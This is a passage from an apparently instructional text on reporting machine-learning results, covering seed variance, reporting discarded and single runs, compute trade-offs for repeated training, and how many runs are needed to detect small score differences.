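The large model leads by 4.8 points, but if its scores vary as much as the small model's, a single run would have to differ from the mean of five by about 6.3 points for the difference to be significant. The entry on training length shows that nobody checked whether 500 steps suits the large model.

Listing every score takes little space and lets readers calculate whatever statistics they need. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) does this for four seeds so that readers can see whether all the runs changed in the same direction or one run shifted the mean.

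Discarded runs belong in the report because omitting them can turn an average over all runs into an average over selected ones. Choi and colleagues found that almost no model card described more than one training run, and they call for recipe cards to include discarded runs too.

Marking results that come from a single run keeps readers from assuming that every result in a table rests on the same number of runs. *TALES* (2025), a benchmark of text adventure games, averages its main results over five seeds and states that one model, Claude Fable 5, had only one. Those seeds repeat the evaluation, not the training, but the same note would work for fine-tuning.

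### When repeated runs cost too much

The usual objection to repeated runs is that training the largest models several times takes too much compute. *SPICE* (2026), a study of pre-training on many machines at once, uses one seed per setting and devotes its compute to tuning instead. There is a good case for this, since poor tuning can distort a comparison more than an unlucky seed.

*SPICE* also cites a related study in which validation loss had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 across four seeds, and it rounds its own losses to two decimal places. Even at that spread, two single runs would have to differ by about 0.03 to be distinguishable from chance, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is weak evidence of a real difference.

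The objection is weaker for fine-tuning, which usually takes far less compute than pre-training. A project that has already run 50 search trials can repeat its final recipe five times for about 10% more compute. Bajgar and colleagues mainly criticize researchers who have the resources for many runs but use them to find a better-looking score. If a project barely has the resources for one run, they suggest studying models small enough to evaluate properly.

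Another option is to test fewer settings and run each one more often. With thirty runs, testing ten settings three times each gives 95% intervals of about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, while testing three settings ten times each narrows this to about 0.7. A sensible compromise is to search with single runs and save the repeats for the final comparison.

Repeated runs are most useful on the split that the main claim depends on. In the timetable example, that means training the large model four more times and scoring it on the new routes. If both models then had five runs and a standard deviation of about 2 points, a gap of 3 points would be enough to support the claim.

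*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) instead runs each of several model sizes and training setups once and tests whether the same trend appears across them. This design supports only a claim about the general trend.

If the researcher can't do more runs, they can make a weaker claim. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. A team that can do only 16 runs per method shouldn't claim a 2-point improvement. With one run of the large timetable model, the researcher can report that this run scored 66.8%, but not that larger models handle new routes better.
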